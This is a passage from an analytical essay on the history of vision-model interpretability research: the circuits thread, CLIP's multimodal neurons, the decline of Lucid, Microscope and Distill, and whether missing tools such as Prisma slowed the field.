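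Schubert and colleagues also found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network, as in InceptionV1. The team extracted the same fine and coarse components from the weights of AlexNet, ResNet and InceptionV3. This is better evidence for universality than *Zoom In* offered, because it covers both the neurons and how the networks build them. But it still concerns only one family of neurons, in an early part of networks trained on photographs.

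### Patterns across whole layers

Rotated copies occur well beyond these two families. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons that detect the same feature at different angles, sizes or colours, or in mirror image. They called this equivariance because changing the image in one of these ways has much the same effect as switching from one neuron to another. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become common in the middle ones.

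In the dog-head circuit, for example, InceptionV1 has separate sets of neurons over three layers for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. Later neurons combine the two sets and respond to a head facing either way. The network could have used a simpler method, such as looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

To test whether InceptionV1 learns families of rotated features, the researchers trained a new network in which they forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. If InceptionV1 does learn such families, the new network should learn similar ones, and it developed counterparts to the curve, boundary and fur detectors. The new network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, so the experiment is better evidence of which features form than of whether forced symmetry is useful.

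InceptionV1's modules run several branches in parallel, and Voss and colleagues also found that neurons with related functions tend to be in the same branch. In module 3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour are in a branch with only 32 of the module's 256 neurons. In module 3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of the module's 480. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be below one in 10⁸ for the first group and below one in 10²⁰ for the second.

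The researchers chose these groups after seeing the neurons, so the exact probabilities overstate the evidence against chance, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation. Filter size is a more plausible one, because both branches use larger filters than their neighbours, but size alone doesn't explain why the branch in 3a specializes in colour and the one in 3b in curves.

The researchers found similar divisions when they retrained AlexNet and when they trained other networks with two branches. In networks whose first layers have no branches, the weights between the first two layers showed that the largest difference in how neurons connect was between colour and black and white, and the second largest appeared to be fineness of detail. The branches may therefore make visible a structure that would form anyway. The evidence was thinner for later layers, though *Uncovering Branch specialization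 in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) later reported further examples there.

In an invited comment on this article, Matthew Nolan, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, and the doctoral student Ian Hawes wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each brain area to need its own developmental mechanism. They found it striking that specialization arose in these networks without branch-specific rules. They also pointed out major differences between networks and brains and asked whether the comparison could lead to testable predictions.

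The other two articles are about weights. The first collects methods for displaying them, chiefly by labelling each neuron with its feature visualization so that a reader can see what a weight connects. The second investigates how and why horizontal stripes, called weight banding, form in the final-layer weights of common vision models. These weights vary more between rows than within a row, so the layer treats the top and bottom of an image differently.

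### CLIP and the apple labelled "iPod"

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in Distill, but outside the thread. It was the group's last large result on vision models. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. As issue #63 of the machine learning newsletter *Dynamically Typed* explains, users can create their own classifier with CLIP by describing the categories in ordinary language.

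Goh and colleagues applied feature visualization and dataset examples to the part of CLIP that processes images and found neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to images of the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the same films and comics. A neuron for Donald Trump responds to his face and his campaign's hats. Other neurons respond to regions, emotions, religions or holidays, and one responds to thanks written in English, French, German or Spanish.

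Some of these associations are stereotypes. A neuron for immigration responds to Latin America, and one for terrorism responds to the Middle East. The method revealed them without anyone having to guess which associations to test.

Goh and colleagues could mislead CLIP with a pen and paper because the same neurons respond to objects and to words. CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but when they attached a note reading "iPod" to the apple, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty.

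The test does not establish that CLIP confuses apples with music players, because CLIP had to choose a single category and none of the options described an apple with a note on it. More precise captions considerably reduce such errors. Stanislav Fort then showed how strongly writing affects CLIP. When he added the correct handwritten label to every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. He could still make CLIP fail by altering the pixels imperceptibly.

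Studying single neurons did not explain everything CLIP could do. CLIP can often tell whether a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which part of the region. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for San Francisco and no sign that CLIP combined "California" with "city" to identify it.

### What the thread left unfinished

The published families cover 1,056 neurons, about 11 per cent of InceptionV1 by Distill's count of 10,000 neurons, or 18 per cent of its roughly 5,800 output channels. Only the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors, 25 neurons in total, received articles of their own. The group believed it understood about 3,000 neurons quite well, but the thread documents only some of them.

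Detailed work was slow, and the curve detectors took longer than the week Cammarata and colleagues had expected. They argued that people could still understand a whole network, because they had grasped the curve detectors' basic function at first glance. A quick look is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it gives weaker evidence than the tests that made the curve result convincing.

Several promised articles never appeared in the thread:

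- A third article on curve detectors would have compared them across models. It could have provided the systematic evidence for universality that *Zoom In* lacked.
- Olah and colleagues planned an article on the dog-head circuit in which they would edit the weights to test their explanation. Without it, the thread has no comparable test of a circuit for a complex object.
- They also promised broad overviews of all the features they understood, but the published overview stops after the fifth layer.
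- They looked forward to articles by Stefan Sietzen, a participant in the Slack channel who had taken up many of their ideas. He is not among the thread's authors.

Distill's page for the thread still tells readers to expect more articles.

Interest grew much faster than the number of authors. The Slack workspace that hosted the channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* appeared in 2020 and more than 600 by the end of January 2021. The thread lists nine authors, at least seven of whom had worked at OpenAI.

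## When each tool and the journal stopped

The last article of the circuits thread appeared in April 2021, a month after Lucid's last release and less than three months before Distill suspended publication. Lucid's notebooks could still run on Google's servers for another year, and the library's owner archived the repository after that. The archiving is the most visible of these events, but its date does not reliably show when work on Lucid ended.

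### Lucid's last release, commit and push

Four events in the life of a code library are easy to confuse:

- A release is a numbered version that the developers publish for others to install.
- A commit is a recorded change to the code. A substantive commit changes what the software does, while a minor one might correct a spelling mistake.
- A push uploads commits to the shared repository. They may go to a side branch that never becomes part of the main version.
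- Archiving makes the repository read-only. The owner changes a setting, and the code stays the same.

Lucid's developers created the repository on 25 January 2018, about six weeks before Google announced the library. Safety CLI, a database of security problems in Python packages, lists 16 versions up to 0.3.8, which came out on 20 December 2018. Version 0.3.10 followed 27 months later, on 19 March 2021. The software-security company Snyk counts 17 versions in total, so there were no releases between those two. PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages, still lists 0.3.10 as the latest version.

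That gap covers the launch of Microscope and nearly all of the circuits thread. The group did its best-known work with Lucid while no new version was released. Researchers who work on a library can run the newest code straight from the repository, so release dates are weak evidence of whether the builders were still using their own tool.

Version 0.3.10 added CLIP in the same month that Goh and colleagues published their article on it. In the release note (SourceForge, 2021), the maintainer calls this version the "first release in a while" and says its main purpose was to check that new versions could go out again. The maintainer was also testing automatic releases. People seldom automate releases for a library they are about to abandon, so any decision to stop probably came later.

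The last commit is harder to date. In November 2024, Snyk listed both the last release and the last commit as four years old. These rounded ages could be off by several months, but they place the last commit near the last release. Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software, dates the last push to 6 February 2023 and gives no date for the last commit. Both indexes could be right if Snyk counts only changes to the main branch and the 2023 push went to a side branch. In that case, substantive work on Lucid ended around spring 2021, and the later push is not evidence that it continued.

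Push dates can also mislead in other ways. OpenAI made its own public copy of the repository on 4 February 2019, but Ecosyste.ms lists the copy's last push as 25 January 2019, ten days earlier. The copy presumably inherited that date from the original. OpenAI had added nothing to the copy by September 2024, so any maintenance OpenAI did went into Google's repository or stayed private.

Neither index gives the date of archiving. The newest issue (a public bug report or request) in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow/lucid issues and pull requests* is number 308, which a user opened in about autumn 2023. Nobody can open an issue in an archived repository, and Snyk already marked Lucid as archived in November 2024. The owner therefore archived it between those dates, at least two and a half years after the last release.

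By January 2025, about 4,700 GitHub users had starred the repository, and it had 85 open issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), which Snyk counted as 76 issues and nine pull requests. Lucid was still in some use in September 2025, when its Ecosyste.ms page showed 398 downloads in the previous month and 126 other repositories that depended on it. Automated systems account for some downloads of any package, so probably only a small number of people downloaded it.

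### How unchanged code stopped working

Lucid's code depends on other software that kept changing. A Lucid notebook on Colab, Google's free notebook service, ran only if Lucid, TensorFlow 1, the installed version of Python and the machine Google supplied were all compatible. Google updated these machines every few weeks. A maintainer normally adapts a library to such updates, and without one the first incompatible update breaks it.

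Google released TensorFlow 2 in September 2019. In version 1, a program first builds a graph, a complete plan of the calculation, and then runs it. Lucid was built to work this way. Its command `load_graphdef` loads the graph for InceptionV1, and Lucid then attaches the image it is optimizing to the graph's input. By default, TensorFlow 2 instead runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. TensorFlow's migration guide calls this a "fundamentally different programming paradigm" and lists further changes, including to how the framework handles variables and compares values. It also describes switches that restore most of the old behaviour one piece at a time. Lucid could therefore be converted, but someone had to do the work and check the results.

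For almost three years, Colab users could run a notebook on TensorFlow 1 by putting the command `%tensorflow_version 1.x` at the top, even after Colab made TensorFlow 2 the default. Lucid's README warned that the library did not currently support TensorFlow 2 and told Colab users to add the command before importing TensorFlow. The notebooks kept working, but they depended on a feature that Google could withdraw.

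On 30 January 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it was standardizing on PyTorch, having used many frameworks in earlier projects, so that its teams could more easily create and share optimized versions of their models. The change did not affect Lucid's existing notebooks, which ran on Google's machines with Google's framework, TensorFlow. But it made Lucid more awkward to use for new work, because a model trained in PyTorch must be converted to a TensorFlow graph before Lucid can load it.

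The circuits thread opened about six weeks after the announcement, and Microscope about eleven weeks after it. Both relied on Lucid, a library for the framework that OpenAI had just decided to leave. The policy allowed this, as VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would "primarily use PyTorch" but would still use other frameworks where there was a specific technical reason. So the switch did not stop the group's work on vision, but it left Lucid on a framework that was no longer OpenAI's main one and may have made it less attractive to maintain.

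Lucid kept its reputation for some time after its last release. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a project for an AI safety course from about October 2021, names Microscope and Lucid as the obvious places to start before writing a version from scratch.

Every Lucid notebook that relied on Colab's command for switching to TensorFlow 1 broke in August 2022, when the command stopped working. Google's *Release notes* (2025) for Colab list "Removed support for TensorFlow 1" among the changes dated 11 August. One user reported the problem as issue 306 in Lucid's repository.

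Lucid's packaging made the failure confusing. A Python package normally lists the other packages it requires, and the installer fetches them. Lucid did not list TensorFlow, because TensorFlow came in separate editions for machines with and without a graphics processor, and requiring one could conflict with the other. A newcomer could therefore install Lucid alongside TensorFlow 2 without a warning about TensorFlow and see an error only when the code ran. They would have had trouble telling this error from their own mistake.

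Users could still install TensorFlow 1.15 by hand, as a reply in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*, a thread on Google's developer forum, recommended. This worked only while Colab used Python 3.7, the newest version for which Google had built TensorFlow 1.15. On 6 December 2022, Google announced the upgrade to Python 3.8 in its release notes and offered the old machines as a fallback until mid-December.

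In *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022* (2022), a programmer reported that an installation command that had "worked perfectly" now produced an error. The installer offered only TensorFlow versions from 2.2.0 to 2.11.0. By August 2025, Colab was running Python 3.12, while Snyk still listed Python 3.7 as the only version Lucid supported.

Lucid's code had not changed, and it should still run on a computer with Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.15. But users had lost the easy access that Colab provided. This mattered most to students and hobbyists, who were less likely to have an older set-up or know how to build one.

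Volunteers tried to repair the library. Pull request 305, which proposed to move Lucid to TensorFlow 2 and make it work on Colab again, drew three comments and stayed open. Issue 307, opened in 2023 under the title "Lucid library maintenance", also stayed open. Another developer published a modified copy of Lucid that supports TensorFlow 2, citing Colab's removal of the switching command as the reason. The official repository lacked someone with the authority to review such a change, accept it and publish a new release.

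Replacements had also appeared well before the notebooks broke. Lucent, a port of Lucid to PyTorch, had its first release in May 2020 and its latest in May 2021, according to piwheels' *torch-lucent*. Sparkier offered a similar package, *Luna*, built on TensorFlow 2.

The Colab change came 16 months after the thread's last article, so it can't have interrupted the thread, but it could have discouraged people from starting such work from late 2022 onwards. The lack of support for TensorFlow 2 may have put off some newcomers earlier, though a single line of code had been enough to work around it.

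### Microscope's undated end

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on 14 April 2020. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2020) lists it with 18 points, compared with 242 for the switch to PyTorch and 470 for Jukebox, a music-generating model. Votes on a general programming site are a poor measure of a tool's value to a few dozen specialists, but they suggest that Microscope did not have a large audience at launch.

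OpenAI had promised to add models and techniques to Microscope within months. The main later addition was CLIP, added in March 2021 alongside the article on its neurons. Lucid gained support for CLIP the same month, so the last known additions to both tools came from the same project.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to Microscope. The launch post is still on the company's website, with its links to individual neurons and its plan to expand, but it doesn't mention what happened to the site later. It is uncertain whether the site still works in late 2026. Its status would not show when development ended, because it could stay online for years without anyone working on it or go offline when OpenAI stopped paying for a server.

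Someone outside OpenAI has since rebuilt part of the collection. A microscope for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, gives each neuron an identifier, beginning with *conv2d0 · Channel 0* in the first layer, and shows a feature visualization and ten dataset examples for it. Each example includes a crop of the region most responsible for the neuron's activation, which helps when a photograph contains several objects. A note describes the images as evidence about a neuron, not a definitive label.

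The rebuild covers only one model and has no plots of responses to synthetic images. It shows that a small project can reproduce the core of Microscope, at least for an old and modest-sized network. It is not evidence that the original is gone, since people also rebuild tools to learn or to improve on them.

### Why Distill stopped

Unlike the two tools, Distill has an exact end date and a long explanation for why it stopped. On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that it might extend indefinitely. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now describes it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021" and is on indefinite hiatus.

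The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. On top of their regular jobs, they often spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams, writing and explanation in early articles, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. They had set a standard they could not keep up, and never settled how much help they owed each author. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure that the process was worth an author's time.

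Running Distill as a journal created conflicts that a website would not have had. An editor might coach an author for weeks and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered co-authorship in return, but an editor who accepts can't also be an independent judge. Because few people had the skills and the interest, the editors wrote a considerable share of the articles themselves, which critics took as a sign of favouritism. The team responded by holding back several articles by editors, even though it thought them valuable. It did not name them, so there is no evidence that they included the circuits articles that never appeared.

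The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had founded Distill on the theory that interactive articles would flourish once a formal journal gave them academic standing. By 2021, they thought that open-minded institutions accepted good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by a journal like theirs. In their view, the main obstacle was the effort that such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. They advised authors to publish on their own websites with Distill's free template. They considered handing the journal to others but decided against it to preserve its character.

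None of these reasons concerns vision models or interpretability. Distill published on machine learning in general, and the hiatus affected every subject it covered. The editors may have left out other motives, but their account does not flatter them and fits the facts they give about the work.

The hiatus also left the circuits thread open. Papers already under review were unaffected, and existing threads could still add articles. Olah and colleagues could have published the promised article on dog heads in Distill after July 2021, but the thread's last article remained the one from April. The hiatus probably made a new article harder to finish, since the editors who would have handled it were exhausted.

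The same few people were behind all of these projects. Olah and Cammarata, who led the circuits work, had contributed to Microscope and drafted the hiatus announcement with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. Schubert, one of Lucid's principal authors, was also a main contributor to Microscope. Some of the group were changing employers and research subjects at about the same time. One small group running short of time could have caused all three endings, so they are not independent signs of a field in decline.

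### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2018 | Lucid's developers create its repository |
| 6 March 2018 | Google announces Lucid |
| 20 December 2018 | Lucid 0.3.8 comes out, the last release for 27 months |
| September 2019 | Google releases TensorFlow 2, which Lucid does not support |
| 30 January 2020 | OpenAI standardizes on PyTorch |
| March 2020 | The circuits thread opens in Distill |
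| April 2020 | OpenAI launches Microscope |
| 19 March 2021 | Lucid 0.3.10, the last release, adds CLIP |
| April 2021 | The last article of the circuits thread appears |
| 2 July 2021 | Distill begins its hiatus |
| 11 August 2022 | Colab drops TensorFlow 1, and Lucid's notebooks stop working there |
| 6 December 2022 | Colab moves to Python 3.8, which also ends the workaround |
| 6 February 2023 | Last push to Lucid's repository |
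| Between autumn 2023 and November 2024 | Lucid's owner archives the repository |
| No known date | OpenAI stops adding to Microscope |

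## The case that missing tools held vision research back

Lucid's notebooks broke too late to have stopped the circuits thread, but a lack of tools could still have kept new researchers from continuing its work. Joseph and colleagues made this argument in their April 2025 paper on the Prisma toolkit. Their argument covers more than the loss of Lucid, which never offered most of what a researcher needs to study a vision transformer.

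### The work before the first question

Suppose a student wants to know which part of a vision transformer recognizes cats' ears. Without a shared library, the student has four jobs to do before testing any idea:

- Load the model and find its parts. Suppliers of the same design often name and arrange the weights differently.
- Write hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network has computed its output. A hook can save that output or replace it.
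- Cache the activations, which means saving them for many images so that the network need not run again for every new question.
- Write displays that lay the numbers over the image and show which patches a part responds to.

An experienced programmer can do all of this, but mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. For example, a hook placed just before a normalization step instead of just after it still returns plausible numbers, but they mean something different.

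Caching activations also takes planning because they need so much storage. CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP that cuts the image into patches 32 pixels square, has 768 activations at each of 50 positions in every layer. At two bytes per activation, one layer takes up about 77 kilobytes per image. Activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take up about 98 gigabytes for one layer and 1.2 terabytes for all twelve.

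If these jobs take a month, a student with a three-month project loses a third of it. A student who picks a language model can install a library and start on the question the same day. Each such student also adds bug reports, tutorials and comparable results to language-model research, which makes it more attractive to the next student. This feedback is the best reason to take the argument seriously, because it would let a modest practical obstacle have a large effect over several years. The argument is hard to test, however, because students who chose another subject don't show up in the vision literature.

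### What language researchers had

Since 2022, language researchers have had TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a language model's activations under standard names. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists several other tools. NNsight records and changes activations in many kinds of model, SAELens trains and analyses sparse autoencoders on language models, and CircuitsVis provides ready-made displays. *DreamReader* describes vision toolkits as "relatively newer and less unified" and compares Prisma's role in vision to that of TransformerLens in language. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues were presenting their own toolkit, for models that generate images from text, so they too had a reason to emphasize the gap.

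Researchers studying language models kept gaining tools after Prisma appeared. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a language model took to reach an output. Users could generate a graph in the browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, and test a hypothesis by changing the value of a feature. Neuronpedia offered much more than Microscope, which in 2020 had let people browse vision neurons without writing code.

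Complaints about tools also predate Prisma's paper. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 workshop paper, states that language-model methods "remain unusable for multimodal models" because adapting them requires considerable changes. The researchers adapted one method, causal tracing, to BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, and released the code.

However, research on language models also came before the public tools. Researchers at Anthropic published a mathematical account of circuits in language transformers in 2021, a year before TransformerLens was released. They were evidently willing to work without a public library, which suggests that interest in a subject can lead people to build tools, just as tools can attract interest.

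### Why language tools do not simply carry over

Vision transformers and language models have much the same internal structure. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later parts take as input. Prisma's developers could therefore adapt the design of TransformerLens, but they and others had to deal with several differences between the two kinds of model.

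To find out whether a part of a transformer matters, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, then swap activations between the two runs. With images, corrupting the input causes the most trouble. Researchers can corrupt a sentence by replacing one name with another, but a photograph has no equivalent unit. A black box over a zebra hides the zebra, but the model may also respond to the box.

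Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, avoided this problem with a set of ImageNet photographs from which software had removed the main object and filled the gap with plausible background. They then looked for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognize a class. For each later part of the network, they calculated the input as

input = Σ [*i* · *r*(*x*) + (1 − *i*) · *r*(*x̃*)]

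The sum runs over all earlier parts. *r*(*x*) is what an earlier part contributes for the clean photograph, and *r*(*x̃*) is what it contributes for the corrupted one. The value of *i* is 1 if the connection belongs to the proposed circuit and 0 otherwise.

In a simplified example, three earlier parts of a model contribute 4, 1 and 2 to a later part for a clean photograph of a zebra, and 0, 1 and 1 for a corrupted copy without the zebra. If only the first connection belongs to the circuit, the other two take their values from the corrupted copy, and the later part receives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. This is close to the clean total of 7 and far from the corrupted total of 2, so the first connection carries most of the information about the zebra. A library built for language models can do this arithmetic, but it can't create the corrupted photograph.

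Language and vision models also differ in their output. A language model's last step scores every token in a fixed dictionary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. Researchers can apply this step to activations from an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. A vision transformer has no dictionary of patches, so Prisma applies the model's classification step to each patch instead. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labels the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet. The labels can only come from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and some are wrong. Prisma labeled the middle of a green apple as a bagel.

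CLIP doesn't even have a fixed list of categories, so any measurement based on its scores depends on the captions that the user supplies.

Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra position that does not correspond to any patch. It gathers information from the whole image, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. A tool that treats all positions alike would mix this summary with descriptions of single patches. Each patch can also attend to every other patch, whereas a token in a language model like GPT-2 can attend only to the tokens before it.

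Finally, the models learn different tasks. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token, so the error in that prediction is a natural measure of how much an intervention harms the model. Vision transformers may learn to classify images, match them with captions or find patterns in unlabelled ones, and each task needs its own measure. Żukowska and colleagues removed connections according to how each one affected the target class's score relative to other classes. They argued that comparing all of the model's outputs, as researchers do with language models, suits a classifier less well.

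Żukowska and colleagues call the transfer from language to vision "non-trivial", which seems right. Handling the differences between the two requires careful adaptation but no new theory. The differences are large enough to discourage a student with three months, but a small group of programmers could overcome them, as Prisma's developers did.

### What Prisma supplies

Prisma began in 2023 as a much smaller project. Snyk's *vit-prisma* dates version 0.1.4 of the package to 10 March 2024. The README for that version, Joseph's *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, describes code for training vision transformers and a set of miniature models, but lists interpretability tools as "Coming soon". Joseph called the miniature models "mice" because they were small stand-ins for larger ones. The one-layer mouse classified 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the four-layer mouse 33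 per cent. Joseph also offered $5 to $20 for each conceptual error found in the code.

The developers' repository soon contained experiments as well as the package. In an early one, Joseph replaced the output of a single attention head at the class token, and the model's prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. Hooks make this kind of test easy because the researcher only has to specify the head and the replacement.

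By April 2025, Prisma let researchers use the same commands on more than 75 image and video models. It could cache activations, analyse circuits and display the results, and it came with tutorials and more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders. A student with the question about cats' ears could now skip most of the four preparatory jobs if Prisma supported the model.

The autoencoders also differed unexpectedly between vision and language. Those for CLIP-B/32 used more than 500 active features per patch, while comparable ones for GPT-2 Small, a language model, used between 12 and 74 per token. Both models have 768 activations at each position, so the vision autoencoders reduced the number of values to interpret far less than the language ones did. CLIP-B/32 divides a photograph into 49 patches, which leaves at least 24,500 feature values to interpret per photograph.

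One likely reason is that a patch contains more information than a token. A token is one entry from a dictionary, while a patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values and may show parts of several objects with their textures and lighting. The training task may also contribute. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a caption can mention almost anything in the picture, so retaining many details helps with the task.

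The number of active features also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. *From What to How* (2025) used autoencoders that keep a preset number of features active, which was 64 out of 30,000 for several versions of CLIP. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for CLIP-B/32, but it suggests that not every useful vision autoencoder needs hundreds of active features.

Joseph and colleagues also found cases in which replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation reduced the model's error. An approximation normally increases the error because it loses information. The approximation may have removed noise in these cases, but the lower error alone doesn't establish that.

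These findings complicate the argument about missing weights. A released autoencoder saves a newcomer from having to train one, but a person can't easily read an explanation that lists 500 features for a single patch. Better tools would have let vision researchers discover this difficulty sooner, but would not have removed it.

### The ports of Lucid

Lucent, the PyTorch port of Lucid, was first released in May 2020, two months after the circuits thread opened and more than two years before Lucid's notebooks stopped working on Colab. If losing Lucid held people back, a working replacement should have brought at least some of them in.

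Lucent closely followed Lucid. The quickstart example in Lucent's README makes a picture of neuron 4a:476 in InceptionV1 with a command almost identical to Lucid's. Lucent's developers also rebuilt several of Lucid's notebooks, including those for activation grids and for reconstructing an image from its activations, and users could run them on Colab. They had no connection with OpenAI's team, although they wrote in the README that they "would love" to have one, and they directed users to the Distill Slack channels for Lucid and circuits.

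Lucent's upkeep was less impressive. Its developers describe it in the README as "pre-alpha", meaning unfinished. Its releases span one year, and the latest came in May 2021, a month after the thread's last article. This does not prove that people stopped using Lucent, since a library can remain useful without new releases, but someone usually extends a tool that many researchers depend on.

Researchers who preferred TensorFlow could use Luna, which Sparkier described as under active development but "not production-ready". Sparkier and Lucent's developers both sent users to the Distill Slack for discussion, so both projects depended on the community around Lucid.

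Larger organizations also offered feature visualization. Captum, a general interpretability library for PyTorch that Meta started, had a project for it. The software company Salesforce included it in OmniXAI, a collection of methods for explaining models. Its tutorial, *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*, refers readers to Distill's 2017 article and uses VGG16, another older image classifier, without needing any part of Lucid. A user can choose a layer, neuron or direction as the objective, or combine several with different weights, and then run 300 steps of optimization.

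The basic procedure is also short enough to write from scratch. The 2021 student project needed only 50 lines of code. Such a program lacks some of Lucid's options and may produce worse pictures, but it takes only days to write.

Lucid's decline therefore cannot explain much of the stall by itself. Researchers could still make pictures of neurons in both major frameworks, yet no second circuits thread followed. The ports may have been used less because they were less well known, since Lucid was still getting hundreds of downloads a month in 2025, years after its last release. Even so, a researcher who wanted to study InceptionV1 would have found Lucent with a quick search.

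### Pictures without circuits

Someone who blames missing tools could reply that the ports restored only part of what the circuits researchers had used. Lucent, Luna and OmniXAI visualized what neurons respond to but did not help researchers trace the connections between them.

This reply is weak for InceptionV1. Lucid was also mainly a program for making pictures, and Cammarata and colleagues worked out the curve circuit largely from the weights, which anyone who loads the model can read.

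The reply is much stronger for vision transformers. A convolution applies the same weights to every image, so the weights between two neurons show directly how one affects the other. Attention recalculates for each image how much one patch draws on another. Each component also reads the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream, so it can receive information from any of them. Researchers therefore have to record activations, change them and measure the effect, which requires hooks and patching.

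Shared code is especially valuable because there are so many possible connections to test. ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. If every head can influence every head in a later layer, there are 66 pairs of layers with 144 connections each, or 9,504, before counting the network's other components. Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input, which left 792 connections between heads and layers, one-twelfth as many. Without a library, each new group would have to find and test such shortcuts for itself.

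The timing also supports the case that missing tools held vision research back. The vision transformer appeared in October 2020, and Lucent's releases ended seven months later. Tools designed for the neurons of convolutional networks offered little help to anyone who wanted to study the newest image models in 2022 or 2023. If missing tools did hold the research back, they most likely did so in those years.

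This version of the argument, however, is about the lack of a library for vision transformers rather than the end of Lucid or Microscope, and it doesn't explain why nobody built one sooner. The technical obstacles were moderate, and from 2022 developers could have used TransformerLens as a model. Prisma, released in March 2024, had nine contributors and 179 stars on GitHub about nine months later, according to Snyk, so a large organization wasn't necessary. The most obvious explanation for the delay is that few people wanted such a library enough to write it, which would make the lack of tools partly a result of low interest.

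### Who used Prisma

Joseph and colleagues have an interest in claiming that missing tools held vision research back, because this makes their toolkit, Prisma, more valuable. Their interest doesn't discredit the claim, since people who build tools have often struggled without them. But it does make evidence from other groups more important, and the most direct evidence would be a series of vision papers that relied on Prisma once it was available.

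Żukowska and colleagues used Prisma to adapt two language-model methods for comparison with their own. Both methods use gradients to estimate the importance of connections instead of testing each one separately. The group, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, had a new method to promote but no toolkit. The library saved them work on the comparison, but they could probably have done the project without it.

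Six other vision-model papers from May 2025 onwards give a rough idea of how common such use was, though they are not a systematic sample. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites a related study by Joseph's group, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites both that study and Prisma, though a citation does not show that anyone ran the code.

In the other four, including *From What to How*, the researchers trained their own sparse autoencoders or similar dictionaries. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) trained an autoencoder for every layer of a larger CLIP model, using 500 million image patches.

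Sometimes researchers had to train their own autoencoders, because an autoencoder works only for the model and layer it was trained on. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features for the image-processing parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two recent models that handle both images and text, and released their own code. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which attention heads read text in an image. They gave each head its own encoder to keep features from different heads separate, which a standard autoencoder for a whole layer would not have done. They mention the steering study by Joseph's group only as earlier work that did not identify the heads responsible.

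Training an autoencoder also took fairly little computing time. For *From What to How*, it took about three hours for a CLIP B/32 model and 16 hours for the larger L/14 model on a Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017. At the B/32 speed, training 80 autoencoders would take ten days. The missing weights were therefore a modest obstacle for a group with one graphics processor and some experience. A beginner would also have had to find suitable settings, such as the sparsity and the learning rate, which might have taken many failed runs.

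Vision researchers were also publishing work with sparse autoencoders before Prisma's paper appeared. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites two such studies from February 2025, two months before Joseph and colleagues published theirs. Gorton had applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in 2024. An early version of the library was public by then, so it could have helped some researchers, but the growth in this kind of work can't be a response to the full toolkit.

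Tools for image models remain scattered. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) presented another interpretability library, for models that combine vision and language. It supports four model families, including Qwen3-VL and LLaVA 1.5. Vision papers were appearing despite the scattered tools, which suggests that the shortage slowed research without preventing it. But most of these papers came from groups that could write their own code. Shared tools matter most to beginners, and the shortage may affect them considerably more than a list of published papers would suggest.

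## The case that researchers moved to language models first

Lucid and Microscope may have lapsed because their makers had already moved to language models. This account depends on what a few people did in 2020 and 2021, and the most prominent of them explained his reasons at the time.

### Who left OpenAI

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, as host Rob Wiblin says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). Olah then helped found Anthropic, which trains large AI models and studies their safety.

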